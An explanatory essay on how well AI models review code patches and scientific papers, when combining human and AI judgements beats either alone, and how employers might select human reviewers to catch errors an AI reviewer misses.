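### Current AI reviewers

AI reviewers have improved, but they still miss many errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches, or proposed code changes, for the web framework Django. AI agents wrote all the patches, which all passed the usual tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The models could read the code and run their own tests, and they reviewed each patch at several effort settings.

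| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low effort | 33% | 6% | 1.1 | $0.044 |
| Opus, high effort | 55% | 6% | 1.7 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low effort | 35% | 6% | 1.2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, high effort | 51% | 9% | 1.4 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low effort | 22% | 6% | 0.8 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, high effort | 49% | 11% | 1.2 | $0.008 |

More effort raised the catch rate with few extra false alarms. Reviewing a patch twice with the same model may add much less, because none of Opus's verdicts changed when Shen and colleagues had it repeat 20 reviews at high effort. A high-effort review by Opus costs as much as seven seconds of work by a reviewer who earns $60 an hour.

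The catch rates may understate the models' skill. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may have checked something the original request did not require, so accepting the patch may have been reasonable. Shen and colleagues didn't have people review the patches. Giving the same 90 patches to a group of programmers would show how many beat the models and whether they find errors the models miss.

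Scientific papers are a harder test. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had five models search research papers for 713 planted errors, each of which undermined a central claim. The best model, GPT-5, included the right passage among its ten guesses only 39% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but someone would still have to read through the wrong guesses.

Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of 82 real papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

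| | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models are now about a year old, but GPT-5.2's criticisms were fully useful more often than those of each paper's best human reviewer. However, the researchers limited AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, which they describe as a stricter standard for the AI. The limit could also have raised the average by making the models leave out minor points. The top-rated people wrote much longer reviews, and their criticisms received 544 fully positive ratings in total, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2.

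The study can't identify people with a lasting skill, because "top-rated" means the best of a paper's few reviewers, and the same scientists who chose the top-rated reviewers also rated their criticisms. The study also used no planted errors, so it measured the quality of criticisms rather than the share of errors that reviewers caught.

Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper and found that about 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. One AI reviewer could therefore add new criticisms to those of a human panel, but a second AI reviewer would mostly repeat the first.

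### When a person improves on a model

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had some success combining people with a model. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five raters.

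The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for those sentences gained about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing raters the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

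One better rater can be more accurate than several ordinary raters combined. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after more practice, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, more often than the majority vote in the first round. Part of the improvement may be due to selection, since weaker raters may have dropped out. By the second round, the AI's evidence no longer helped, and showing its full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

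In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gained almost nothing by combining human and AI answers. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe would reach 78.0%. Part of that potential gain is luck, since a person who guesses on a yes/no question will often be right when the model is wrong. The researchers tried 260 setups for choosing between human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each setup, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

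Seeing Sonnet's candidate answers also seems to have made people repeat its mistakes. On items Sonnet got wrong, groups working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw its answers.

Mistakes were still less correlated between a person and a model (0.41) than between two models (0.60). If reviewers' misses were correlated as strongly as these mistakes, and each reviewer caught half the errors, a person and a model would together catch about 65% of the errors and two models about 60%.

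Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person with a model does better than either alone. Suppose a physician makes a yes/no diagnosis, sees the AI's, and then decides, always keeping a diagnosis that both share. The final decision can differ from the AI's only if the physician overrules it, so:

final accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases where overruling fixes an AI error − share of cases where overruling rejects a correct AI answer

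The physician therefore improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrulings are right. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Human Correction and checked it against seven clinical datasets. The last column of the table comes from their counts.

| | Physicians alone | AI alone | Physicians with AI | Overrulings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
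| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Physicians improved on the AI in only three cases, the same three in which they were right most of the times they overruled it. In all three, they were already more accurate than the AI without its help.

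Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it, but their counts suggest that the physicians' main problem was sticking with their own diagnoses too often. In those four cases, physicians who began with the right diagnosis and then saw a wrong one from the AI kept their own 85% to 91% of the time. But those who began with a wrong diagnosis and then saw the right one also kept their own 59% to 84% of the time, perhaps because they had committed to it before seeing the AI's. Choosing people who resist AI advice would have made these results worse.

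### The skill to select for when a model checks first

After a model checks work, people still have to judge its claims and find what it missed. Suppose 167 of 1,000 patches are wrong, which is about the rate Shen and colleagues give for Django patches that pass the usual tests. At high effort, Opus would reject about 139 patches, of which 91 are wrong and 48 are sound. It would accept the other 861, of which 76 are wrong.

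Judging the 139 rejections mostly means confirming errors, because the model has already pointed to a possible problem. This work often takes domain expertise. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. An expert dismissed this because researchers at CERN normally keep such material internal. Recognising other false claims only takes careful reading. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, but the paper's methods section described the correction.

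Finding the 76 wrong patches among the 861 is harder because nothing flags them. Errors are easier to miss because they are rare, with fewer than one in ten patches wrong, and because a model has already approved every patch, which invites automation bias. People can still contribute here, since in the study by Kim and colleagues, three AI reviewers together missed about 40% of the human criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported.

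An ordinary screening test could select the wrong person for this second job. The table compares two invented reviewers who check the same 1,000 patches after Opus has reviewed them, and it assumes that someone confirms all 91 of Opus's correct rejections.

| | Reviewer H | Reviewer J |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on all errors | 60% | 50% |
| Catch rate on errors the model misses | 30% | 45% |
| Wrong patches caught by reviewer and model together, out of 167 | 114 | 125 |

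H would score higher on a test with a typical mix of errors, but mostly finds errors that the model already finds. An employer could identify people like J with a test built from errors that the current model misses, much as OpenAI asked its contractors to look for bugs that its critic sometimes missed. The test would also need items without errors that the model accepts.

A separate test could measure how well applicants judge the model's claims by showing them a mix of true and false ones and calculating d′. Someone who is good at confirming errors may be poor at noticing them, and none of these studies measured both abilities in the same people. Until one does, an employer should score the two tests separately and be prepared to hire different people for the two jobs.
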